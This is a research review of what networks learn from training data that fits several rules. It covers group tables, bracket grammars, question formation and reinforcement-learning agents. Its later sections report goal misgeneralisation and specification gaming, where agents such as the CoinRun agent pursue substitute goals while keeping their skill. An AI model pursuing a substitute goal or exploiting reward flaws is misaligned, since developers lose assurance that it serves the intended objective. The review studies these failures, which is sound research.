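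Partial learning could make networks look simple even if they share no third rule. On every ambiguous product, both groups give the same second number, k₁ + k₂, so a network can get this number right without having a consistent way to choose h. Other experiments have found similar partial learning. Gu and colleagues trained networks on 64-element tables that combined a simple two-way component with a random 32-way one. On new products, the networks got the two-way component right more than 98% of the time, but their exact answers were no better than chance. Jeong and colleagues trained S₅ networks on ordinary data. At step 10,000, 96% of the group-related part of the output depended only on whether a rearrangement took an even or an odd number of swaps. Those networks later learned the full table, but networks trained on an overlap might stay at the partial stage.

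The deciding measurement is the agreement score on the 240 ambiguous products of the S₄ pair, using only runs that learned neither table, have a low LLC and have stopped changing. With 24 possible answers, runs that answered at random would agree on about 4% of the products. Runs that had learned the second number but were otherwise random would agree on about 8%, and runs that gave one of the two groups' answers at random would agree on 50%. Agreement of 30% could therefore mean that the runs learned something in common without reaching the same solution.

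As with the eight toys, the average could hide solutions that recur in only some runs. If ten unrelated third functions were equally common, the average would be only about 14%, so the researcher would also have to check individual pairs for clusters. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* makes this kind of comparison for strings of brackets and finds that independently trained models cluster around systematic rules.

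The comparison must also allow for renamed elements. In the six-element example, swapping h = 1 and h = 2 throughout leaves both groups' tables unchanged. A network receives each element as an arbitrary symbol, so if its initial weights are not biased toward any element, it is equally likely to learn a function or the version of that function with the two values swapped. Two runs could therefore learn solutions that differ only by this renaming and still give different answers. Clustering would have to treat the two versions as one solution.

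A symmetry test could help describe any cluster that appeared. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that networks trained on a group's products learn to be *equivariant*, which means that multiplying an input by an element multiplies the output by the same element. A third function can't be fully equivariant for either group. If f(ga, b) = g·f(a, b) for every g, then f(a, b) = a·f(1, b), where 1 is the element that leaves everything unchanged. Both tables contain 1·b = b in the overlap, so f(1, b) = b and f would have to be the group's own multiplication. A researcher could therefore check which products break equivariance and whether they are the same from run to run.

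Repeating the experiment with candidates of exactly equal complexity would also help. The image classifiers reached third solutions mainly when neither candidate had an advantage, but S₄ has a clear advantage over A₄ × Z₂. Two copies of S₅ that differ only in the names of two elements would be perfectly matched. The overlap has the same relation to each copy, so no measure of simplicity could favour one over the other. Coverage would hardly be a problem, because a suitable exchange of names changes only 696 of the 14,400 products, or less than 5%, according to results collected by Vojtěchovský and Wanless.

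### When a run's outcome becomes fixed

Wu and Jaburi trained on the entire overlap at every step, with no randomness after the start, so the initial weights completely determined the result. To find when the result became robust to small disturbances, they took snapshots at regular intervals, added a little random noise to the weights and continued training from there. If the disturbed copies still ended with the same table, the result was in effect settled by the time of that snapshot.

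This commitment came some time after training began, but well before the network's answers on the ambiguous products showed which group it would learn. One run began to move towards A₅ × Z₂ around epoch 600, became more sensitive to noise at about the same time, and then returned to S₅.

Jeong and colleagues found that a small change to a network's initial embedding (the numbers that represent the elements) can change how it computes a multiplication table. Representation theory breaks groups down into elementary building blocks, and S₅ has two equally small blocks, either of which can represent the whole group. In all twenty ordinary runs, the network learned to use the same one. By chance, about 13% of the initial embedding lies in each block. When the researchers raised the other block's share to 15%, the network used that block in three of ten runs, and at 18% it did so in all ten. The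 answers stayed the same because both blocks produce the same products. On an ambiguous training set, where different internal solutions can imply different answers, an equally small change to the embedding might change the answers too.

Networks can partly lose a table they have already learned. Wu and Jaburi first trained networks on random samples of S₅ until they had learned the full table, then continued training them on the overlap with A₅ × Z₂. Every label in the overlap is correct for S₅, so the new examples didn't contradict the table they had learned. Even so, 7% of the networks partly lost S₅ while remaining perfect on the overlap, and a few of these later recovered it. When the experiment started from A₅ × Z₂, 8% partly lost that table.

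The starting weights strongly affected the outcome. About 93% of the networks that had already learned S₅ kept it, while only about 4% of those trained from random weights on the same overlap reached it. The training labels don't constrain the answers where the two tables differ, so something else must have changed those answers in the networks that lost part of S₅, perhaps pressure towards smaller weights or towards more confident answers on the training products. Wu and Jaburi don't report which answers replaced the lost ones. If several networks had switched to the same wrong elements on the same products, that would suggest a shared third function close to S₅.

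## Bracket matching and grammar: when a third rule can be named

Wu and Jaburi found networks that had learned neither multiplication table, but they did not identify what those networks had learned instead. Strings of brackets are simpler, and in an experiment that used them, researchers could identify the third function that 18 small transformers had learned. These models accepted a test string if it opened with "(" and rejected it if it opened with ")".

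### Two rules for brackets

Under the *equal-count* rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, in any order. Under the *nesting* rule, each closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to pair with. A string meets the nesting rule if a running count of opening brackets minus closing brackets never falls below zero and ends at zero. Both rules accept "(())". Only the equal-count rule accepts "())(", because the running count drops to −1 at the third symbol.

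*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced 270 transformers trained on strings that don't distinguish the two rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* examines these models in more detail, mainly to predict each model's rule from its attention patterns. Each model has one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, and was trained with one of three levels of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. For each of the 18 combinations, the researchers trained 15 models with different initial weights and data orders.

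The training set had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, and each model went through it five times. Half of the strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. After training, every model was at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. The models were then tested on 1,000 strings with equal counts but wrong nesting. The equal-count rule accepts all of these and the nesting rule rejects all of them, so a model's accuracy against the nesting rule is the share of test strings it rejects.

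When the researchers plotted the models so that those with similar answers lay close together, three clusters appeared. Models in one cluster accepted nearly all the test strings, as the equal-count rule does, while those in another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule does. The third cluster was the small group that judged by the first symbol, and its members gave nearly identical answers.

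There are only four test strings of length 4:

| String | Equal-count | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
|)( | yes | no | yes |
| )(() | yes | no | no |
| )()( | yes | no | no |
| ))(( | yes | no | no |

The first-symbol rule gives the equal-count answer when a string opens with "(" and the nesting answer when it opens with ")". Unlike in the image experiment, the researchers know which feature of the input determines which candidate's answer the model gives. That feature is sensible because a string that opens with ")" has already broken the nesting rule, and in effect these models check that rule only at the first position.

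### An exact rule that scores 55%

The accuracy of the first-symbol rule depends on the length of the strings. Suppose a string has m brackets of each kind, and every valid test string of that length is equally likely. Of all the arrangements with equal counts, a share 1/(m + 1) are properly nested (a standard result about the Catalan numbers), which leaves m/(m + 1) for the test set. Half of all the arrangements open with ")", and none of those are nested. The share of test strings that the first-symbol rule rejects is therefore

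(1/2) ÷ [m/(m + 1)] = (m + 1)/(2m)

This is 75% at length 4, as in the table, 55% at length 20 and 52.5% at length 40.

The lengths in the actual test set varied. The researchers set m to one more than the number of heads in 19 coin tosses, so the average of 1/m is almost exactly 1/10. Since (m + 1)/(2m) equals 1/2 + 1/(2m), the expected accuracy is 1/2 + 1/20, or 55%. They also discarded repeated strings, but repeats are rare except at short lengths. This matches the study's results, in which about 55% of test strings open with ")" and models that follow the first-symbol rule score about 55%.

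An exact rule can therefore look almost like guessing. A model that rejected a random 55% of the strings would have the same expected score, but two such models would have an agreement score (AS) of only 50.5%. The 18 models agreed on nearly all the strings. They accepted about 45% of the strings, so they can't have agreed just by giving every string the same answer.

Accuracy also can't distinguish a model that judges by the first symbol from one that judges by the last. The two would have the same accuracy, because a string with equal counts that ends in "(" must break the nesting rule too. But at length 20, the first-symbol and last-symbol rules give the same answer on only 48% of the test strings. The researchers had to look at answers to individual strings to identify the first-symbol rule. The models may have learned to use the first symbol because its position is always the same, whereas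 the last symbol's position depends on the string's length.

### The effects of depth and weight decay

All 18 first-symbol models had one layer and were trained without weight decay. They make up 60% of the 30 models with those settings. The other one-layer models all learned the equal-count rule, some with a few errors.

| Layers (90 models each) | Accept every test string | Judge by first symbol | Reject at least 90% | Other |
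|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

Retraining therefore often reproduces the first-symbol rule, but not always. If all 30 one-layer models without weight decay followed their rules exactly, their average accuracy against nesting would be 33% and their AS about 73%. Runs that rejected strings at random at the same rate would have an AS of about 56%. The majority labelling for these models would be the first-symbol rule, since 18 of the 30 reject strings that open with ")" and all 30 accept strings that open with "(". Some of these models have two attention heads and others have four, but the number of heads had no significant effect on accuracy at any depth.

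It makes sense that one-layer models did not learn nesting, because a model has to compute the running count at each position and then check whether any count is negative, which is natural to do in two successive layers. The researchers found attention heads that track these violations only after the first layer, and suggest this may be why one-layer models never learned the rule. The first position is an exception because the count there depends only on the first symbol, which a one-layer model can look up.

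Two-layer models favoured nesting more than three-layer models did, and the three-layer models varied most. Weight decay made the equal-count rule more common in one- and three-layer models but made nesting more common in two-layer models. If weight decay favours simple solutions, which rule counts as simple must depend on the architecture. Architecture has an even larger effect in recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. Li and colleagues found that LSTMs, a common recurrent design, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. In the later study, every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings.

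The random seed also mattered. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order often changed a model's accuracy against the nesting rule by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. The two changes had effects of similar size.

### A leftover from early training

These 18 models must have learned more than the first-symbol rule. On ordinary strings, that rule would accept all the valid ones and half of the invalid ones, so it would be 75% accurate, while the models were at least 99% accurate. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* proposes that the models contain a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism that was useful early in training and became unnecessary later. Under this hypothesis, a model learns to suppress its first-symbol circuit on strings like those in training, but the circuit still determines the answer on unfamiliar ones.

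Weight decay provides some evidence for this. It gradually shrinks weights that no longer help reduce the training loss, so it should remove a leftover circuit. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay learned the equal-count rule.

Many one-layer models that ended with the equal-count rule had rejected about 55% of the test strings at an earlier stage of training. The researchers could check individual answers at only five saved points per model. At those points, one-layer models with an accuracy between 54% and 56% almost always judged by the first symbol. Between the saved points, a different heuristic could have produced the same accuracy. Two- and three-layer models also reached that range during training, but at the saved points they were not using the first symbol.

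The snapshots don't show that any model ever relied on the first symbol to classify ordinary strings. The comparison includes only snapshots with at least 99% accuracy on such strings, so by then the models already had a better method. Evidence that a model relied on the first symbol earlier would have to come from snapshots in which it was only about 75% accurate on ordinary strings and made the errors that the first-symbol rule predicts.

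A simpler account, which needs no suppression, is that the model learned the rule "equal counts, and the first symbol is '('". This rule classifies every training string correctly, because every training string with equal counts is properly nested and therefore opens with "(". The first-symbol check could therefore always stay active without causing a training error. The test strings all have equal counts, so the rule gives the same answers on them as the first-symbol rule.

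The evidence from weight decay and the snapshots fits both accounts, because the first-symbol check is redundant on training strings in either case. The models' confidence might distinguish them. Take two strings whose bracket counts are unequal by the same amount, one starting with "(" and the other with ")". If the models combine both checks, they should reject the second string more confidently, because it fails both. If they suppress the first-symbol circuit on ordinary strings, the first symbol should make little difference to their confidence.

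The snapshots also suggest that the 18 models may not have settled. If other one-layer models passed through a first-symbol stage on the way to the equal-count rule, these 18 might have been doing the same more slowly when training stopped. Training them for longer would show whether the third function lasts.

### Turning statements into questions

Researchers have studied a similar ambiguity in English grammar for much longer. To turn "The cat will eat" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "will" to the front. Two rules fit this example. The *linear* rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the *hierarchical* rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The cat that has slept will eat", where the first auxiliary, "has", belongs to a clause inside the subject. English follows the hierarchical rule, which gives "Will the cat that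 has slept eat?"

The bracket study includes 79 larger transformers trained on this task, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that differ essentially only in their random seeds. On test sentences where the rules conflict, they form only two clusters, one for each rule. All of them were trained without weight decay, so its absence alone is not enough to produce a cluster like the first-symbol one. These models also differ from the one-layer bracket models in size, depth and task, and any of these differences could explain why they have no such cluster.

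The way researchers score questions might also hide a third rule. For these 79 models, the score is the probability that a model gives to the main auxiliary as the first word of the question. But forming a question takes two steps, putting an auxiliary at the front and removing one from its old place, and a model can get one right and the other wrong. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, sorted the outputs of recurrent networks by both steps:

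| Auxiliary at the front | Auxiliary removed | Example | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Main (hierarchical rule) | Will the cat that has slept eat? | 3% |
| First | First (linear rule) | Has the cat that slept will eat? | 7% |
| Main | First | Will the cat that slept will eat? | 24% |
| First | Main | Has the cat that has slept eat? | 0% |
| Main | None | Will the cat that has slept will eat? | 21% |

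In this breakdown, 48% of the outputs have the main auxiliary at the front, so a score based on the first word would count them as hierarchical. Only 3% show both steps of the hierarchical rule. The most common pattern, at 24%, mixes the two rules. Because these are shares of outputs, they don't establish that any one network followed the mixed rule consistently.

The researchers scored only the first word because their best design got the whole question right just 13% of the time on the withheld type of sentence, and many of its errors were repeated, dropped or confused words. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) met the same problem in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, a study of more than 3,500 models. Most networks rarely produced the exact question that either rule predicts. A design that received the correct grammatical structure of each sentence got 69% of whole questions right, while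 all the others were close to 0%. The mismatches were mostly slips unrelated to the choice between the rules.

Sometimes even the first word matched neither rule. The 2018 study found that simple recurrent networks often began with an auxiliary that did not appear in the sentence. In the 2020 study, one version of these networks put the main auxiliary first 43% of the time and the first auxiliary first 45% of the time (medians over 100 runs). Most of the other designs put one or the other first over 98% of the time.

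A different mixed rule appeared in models trained on real speech. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words from recordings of people talking to children, in which almost every yes-or-no question fits both rules. They then recorded which of six versions of each test question each model assigned the highest probability. For both kinds of model, this was most often the version with the first auxiliary at the front and the main auxiliary removed, as in "Has the cat that has slept eat?" The correct version was the second-least-common result.

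Yedetore and colleagues describe this preference as partly linear and partly hierarchical. It is the only combination that made up 0% of the outputs in the 2018 breakdown, so the two experiments are not evidence of a single third rule that networks learn from ambiguous questions. The preference may also have little to do with forming questions. Removing the main auxiliary leaves "that has slept" intact, while removing the first one can leave an obviously wrong phrase such as "who seen a boy". A model that only favoured familiar word sequences might rank the versions similarly. Because the results are averages over ten runs, it is hard to tell whether individual models had a consistent rule or mixed several.

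### Is rule-following all or nothing?

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* cites its clusters as evidence that rule-following is "a categorical phenomenon, not a continuum". If so, a model either adopts a rule or doesn't, and intermediate scores should be rare.

Similar divisions appear when researchers measure whether a model can do a task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition and tested them on longer problems than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. It found that some abilities appear suddenly and at random points in training, when a model learns the attention pattern that the task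 needs. But a model that fails at a task isn't necessarily following a rival rule, so these results are only indirect evidence about ambiguous training sets.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained transformers to form questions, using 50 seeds for each training set. Half of the training examples were ambiguous questions. In the other half, the model only had to copy a statement, so they could vary the grammar of those statements without revealing which question rule was correct. Models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when the copied statements all had a clause between the subject and the main verb, as in "The cat that has slept will eat", but all 50 runs failed to learn it when none of the statements did.

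Mixtures of the two kinds of statement made many runs unstable. Accuracy stayed perfect on ordinary questions but swung up and down on the test questions. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by saving each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the change in test accuracy from one snapshot to the next. The runs with little change all ended at 0% or 100% test accuracy, as the all-or-nothing view predicts. Runs that changed more applied their rules less consistently.

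Qin and colleagues note that the scores form two clear groups only when they exclude unstable runs. Some runs remained unstable to the end of training, even with a decreasing learning rate, so a developer who stopped at a fixed step could easily get a model with an intermediate score. The researchers attribute the instability to competition between the two rules. They cite *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) as having shown that both rules can coexist during learning. That paper switches off attention heads in a trained transformer to look for separate parts that follow each rule. A network that contained both rules could change its answers while its training accuracy stayed the same, much as a leftover first-symbol circuit could affect only unfamiliar strings.

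Many of the bracket models also had intermediate scores. Only three of the 270 rejected every test string, as the nesting rule requires. Of the 180 models with two or three layers, roughly 130 were not close to either candidate, even counting 90% accuracy as close to nesting. In 53% of the models, accuracy against nesting stayed below 20% or above 80% for the last part of training. The first-symbol models account for about 7 percentage points of the remaining 47%, so around 40% of the models neither stayed near a candidate nor learned the named third rule.

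Some of those models might have reached a candidate with more training. Models generally took longer to stabilise on nesting than on equal counts, often long after mastering ordinary strings. But intermediate behaviour was also common in older recurrent designs. In one simple recurrent design from the 2020 study by McCoy and colleagues, the typical run used both rules, and accuracy against the hierarchical rule had a median of 64% and ranged from 17% to 90% across runs.

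A model can also follow a rule on one type of sentence but not another. Qin and colleagues found this in a second task, where models changed past-tense verbs to the present and had to choose between singular and plural forms. The two candidate rules were to make the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. When only 5% of the training sentences had a clause between subject and verb, most models tended to follow the nearest-noun rule in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", but performed at about chance in sentences such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here".

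Stable training doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a general rule, either. When the copied statements in the question task had fewer than five different grammatical structures, training was stable but the models didn't commit to either rule. With only one structure, they applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that structure or a similar one. On very different sentences, their accuracy fell to about 25%, which Qin and colleagues interpret as random behaviour. They may be right, but a consistent third rule could also produce 25% accuracy, as one produced 55% for the brackets. Comparing the 50 runs' answers on those sentences would show whether the answers had anything in common.

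## Agents trained with an ambiguous goal

The models described so far learned to give an answer for each input. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent instead takes a series of actions in an environment, such as steps through a maze, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. The agent's goal can be ambiguous. If the reward is always on a yellow line, an agent can collect it by heading for yellow things, for lines, or for something else that distinguishes yellow lines from their surroundings.

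### Intact skill, wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

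The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal but kept its skill, without which it would have died or got stuck. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Informal discussion of the problem goes back to at least 2016, and the name comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022). They stress that it can happen even when the developer has specified the reward correctly. In *specification gaming*, by contrast, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward itself.

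*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world changes and another of what earns reward. Improving the world model would probably reduce failures caused by a lack of skill. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for telling the two failures apart. It compares the probability of an agent's path averaged over possible goals with its probability averaged over policies (rules for choosing actions) that have no goal. They tried it in a small grid where any open square could be the goal. The test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a path that led to the goal's old position, and about 7% for one where the agent got stuck. Such a test could detect a third goal that nobody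 had named, because it includes every open square as a possible goal. However, it needs a prior probability for each possible goal, and the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin could be trying to reach the end wall or just to keep moving right, so it is easy to name one goal and miss the other. To separate the two, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, typically gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The critic and the part of the system that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, though both belonged to the same trained system.

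In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and the researchers reversed the ratio for testing. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying. This serves neither of the obvious goals, because it opens no chests and collects no keys.

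### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition of an ambiguous goal. Let U be the training objective, Ũ another goal, and S the set of conditions under which the agent trains, such as different distributions of mazes. The environment is ambiguous between the two goals if

for every σ in S, U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies under σ.

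The ambiguity matters when the goals *substantially diverge*, meaning that under some other condition every policy that is optimal for Ũ performs very badly on U. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may return any agent that is optimal for U throughout S, it may return one that misgeneralises. An agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is also optimal in training, so the method could return that agent.

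The definition compares goals in pairs, but any number of goals can be ambiguous with one another. In mazes where the only object is a yellow line, "reach yellow things", "reach lines" and "reach anything bright in the green part of the image" all have the same optimal policies. Friedl and colleagues' result is only that a method that doesn't favor any of these goals may return any of them. It doesn't show which is likely, and neither does the count of sixteen patterns for the eight toys.

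Requiring identical sets of optimal policies is stricter than necessary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) requires only that every policy optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the true one. Suppose a maze has two equally distant pieces of cheese, the true goal is to reach either, and the substitute is to reach the left one. The sets of optimal policies differ, because going right satisfies only the true goal. But an agent that always goes left still earns full reward, so training never corrects it.

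### The yellow line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, leaving out cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The researchers interpreted this as the agent generalising by colour rather than shape.

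Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. This made the line disappear about half of the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. If the two disappeared independently, an agent that had no preference and went to whatever it could see would choose the gem about 65% of the time. The observed 89% is well above that, but it is weaker evidence of a preference than it first appears.

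They therefore built a simpler maze, always 5 × 5 and with no dead ends, so an agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours and ended each test episode when the agent reached either object. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

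Most experiments used 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. The researchers trained each agent for 10 million steps, then tested it on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured preference as the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first, and skill by average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement.

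An agent that pursues only one object will still sometimes touch the other first. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by testing an agent on a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent touched the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they count touching one object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, and most remained skilful. Several had no preference but were still skilful. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had learned only to seek yellow, changing the line from red to green should have made no difference.

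### One colour channel

An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has high values in the red and green channels and zeros in the blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line on a black background using only the red channel or only the green one, but it can't detect objects that are absent from the channel it uses.

The table gives the choices that each simple rule predicts on a black background:

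| Agent responds to | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | gem | gem | no preference |
| Lines | red line | green line | no preference |
| Red channel | no preference | gem | red line |
| Green channel | gem | no preference | green line |

Each channel rule is a third function. The original test could not have revealed the green-channel rule, because an agent following it chooses the yellow gem over the red line, just as an agent that has learned "yellow" does.

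Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a choice between a red line and a green line. Many agents had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The rest split roughly evenly between red and green. The agents that preferred red lost some skill in this test, while those that preferred green did not.

If the channel explains the apparent preference for colour, agents that choose the green line over the red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. A linear regression across the 100 agents supported this: channel preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem (R² = 0.56). The researchers had expected a closer fit. With 1,000 test mazes per agent, chance adds only about 1.6 percentage points of error to each preference, so measurement noise can't explain most of the remaining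 variation. The relationship may not be linear, or the agents may also use something besides the channel.

The agents that preferred the green line to the yellow gem likely learned about shape as well as colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents had learned to use the green channel, but both objects are bright in that channel, so it alone would give no preference. The agents may have learned something closer to "a line in the green channel". One agent from the black-background experiment preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and the researchers suspect that it had learned about both shape and colour.

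Another experiment removed the choice of channel by training 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red channel. The researchers then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. They expected no misgeneralisation, but the agents divided about evenly between the two, and the researchers don't explain why. Some agents may have followed shape, because a yellow line looks exactly like the red training line in the red channel. The others may have followed colour or avoided anything that appeared in the green channel. The arbitrary choice of channel is therefore a good explanation for much of the original result, but not for all the differences between runs.

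### How much of the third goal is reproducible

Retrained agents rely on the same kind of cue, but not necessarily the same cue. Many agents found the yellow line mainly through one color channel, and the seed influenced which channel they used. A developer could predict that a new agent would probably rely on color channels, but not whether it would go to a red line or a green one. In the terms used for the eight toys, this resembles a split between two third functions, with some runs in between.

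The background affected how even that split was. With the game's ordinary textures, most agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, while many chose the green line over the gem. Both results would be expected if the green channel were the more common choice. On black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines looked much more alike. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that the textures are not equally bright in all three channels, which may have made the line easier to find in one of them. A preference that looks stable across seeds can therefore depend on the background.

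Agents that chose each object about half of the time also fit neither candidate. They may still have followed a consistent rule, such as going to the nearer object. If they all followed the same rule, they would choose the same object in any given maze. Episode length is a partial check, because an agent that always goes to the nearer object should finish sooner than one that sometimes goes to the farther one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report each agent's overall preference but not whether different agents chose the same object in individual mazes, so these agents may share a third goal or may be choosing at random.

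A few agents behaved unlike almost all the others. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. A strong preference over 1,000 mazes is not a sampling accident, although searching so many results will always turn up extremes.

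Outliers like these are easy to miss. If one run in 512 behaves in a certain way, a set of 100 runs has about an 82% chance of containing none. An outlier would not show up in an average agreement score either, because a single unusual agent barely changes the average.

### Comparing one agent with another

Checking whether two image classifiers agree is simple because each gives one answer per picture. For agents, it makes more sense to start both from the same position in the same maze and compare which object each reaches first. Comparing their individual steps would count different routes to the same object as disagreement.

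Accidental contact lowers agreement even between agents with the same goal. Suppose two agents both have the red line as their goal, and each touches the green one first in 20% of mazes. If these accidents are independent, the agents agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of mazes, which would be the maximum agreement score. Two agents with opposite goals would agree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. In practice, accidents probably depend on the layout and happen to both agents in the same mazes, which would raise agreement between agents with the same goal. Researchers would have to measure the maximum with agents whose goal they already know.

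A baseline for accidents can also reveal a weak preference. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin in CoinRun would pick it up by chance. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin seems to have influenced them slightly. Some agents trained on a red line chose it over a green or blue one well over the expected 80% of the time, which suggests that they were avoiding the other line, perhaps because they treated it as a wall.

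An agent that wanders at random will touch each object first about half of the time, just like a skilful agent with no preference, so skill needs a separate check. Average episode length usually separates the two, but it can mislead. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe agents that solve more than half of the mazes in a few steps and get stuck in the others, giving a median of 4 steps and a mean of 200. They rarely saw this, but counting the episodes in which an agent reaches neither object would reveal such agents.

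### Cheese and corners

In other mazes, the competing goals are an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The agent still relied on location when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. Turner and colleagues (2023) studied the same conflict in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* and looked for the circuits behind a trained agent's choices.

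Abdel Sadek and colleagues built similar mazes and specified both goals in advance. In one version, the cheese was usually in the top left-hand corner during training. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the test mazes separated the two. When training included too few mazes that separated the goals, the standard training method produced agents that earned little reward for the cheese but did well on the other goal. These agents were still skilled and had, on the whole, learned one of the two specified goals.

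The input favored the dish over the cheese. The agent received each maze as a stack of grids, with one for the position of the cheese and six identical ones for the position of the dish. The researchers added the copies to encourage agents to rely on the dish. In the terms that Hermann and colleagues use for image networks, the copies made the dish more available but not more predictive.

Some agents in the corner task collected the cheese in some places but not others, so they had learned neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner". Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. The share of positions where an agent collected the cheese depended on how it had been trained. But the maps of these results show only one of the eight seeds for each training setup, so they don't show whether retraining would give the same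 boundary between the positions where the agent succeeds and those where it fails.

### Preferences among coloured shapes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested colour against shape on a much wider range of objects. They trained 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach objects such as a red cross, in one or two stages and sometimes with a distracting object present. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and counted how often it reached each object first and how often it had reached neither after 200 steps.

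The agents' choices were mostly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict the agent's choices on pairs they had held back. The predictions were right for about 90% of these pairs, excluding near-ties. If the agents had chosen at random, their choices on some pairs would not have predicted their choices on others.

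Shape generally had more influence than colour, the reverse of what the yellow-line experiment seemed to show, but the preference depended on the particular colour and shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Red, green and blue objects each used a single channel, so the choice between channels that complicated the yellow-line experiment did not arise in the same way here.

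Many of the choices fit a simple sum of one value for colour and another for shape. Brown and Young measured the distance between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better. The distance was 0.368 when all outcomes were treated as equally likely, 0.092 when each agent had a separate score for every object, and 0.125 when a colour value was added to a shape value. The sum therefore achieved 88% of the improvement that separate scores did. An agent that values both properties can follow colour in one pair and shape in another, like the linear classifier that blends two cues. But a sum also fits an agent that uses only one property, so the result doesn't show that every agent had learned a blend.

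Earlier training can add goals that the latest task doesn't suggest. One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. Judging by the second stage alone, the candidates would be "red" and "cross", but the agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. Across the agents trained in two stages, features that appeared only in the first goal kept much of their value. Similarly, the networks that had first learned S₅ usually kept it.

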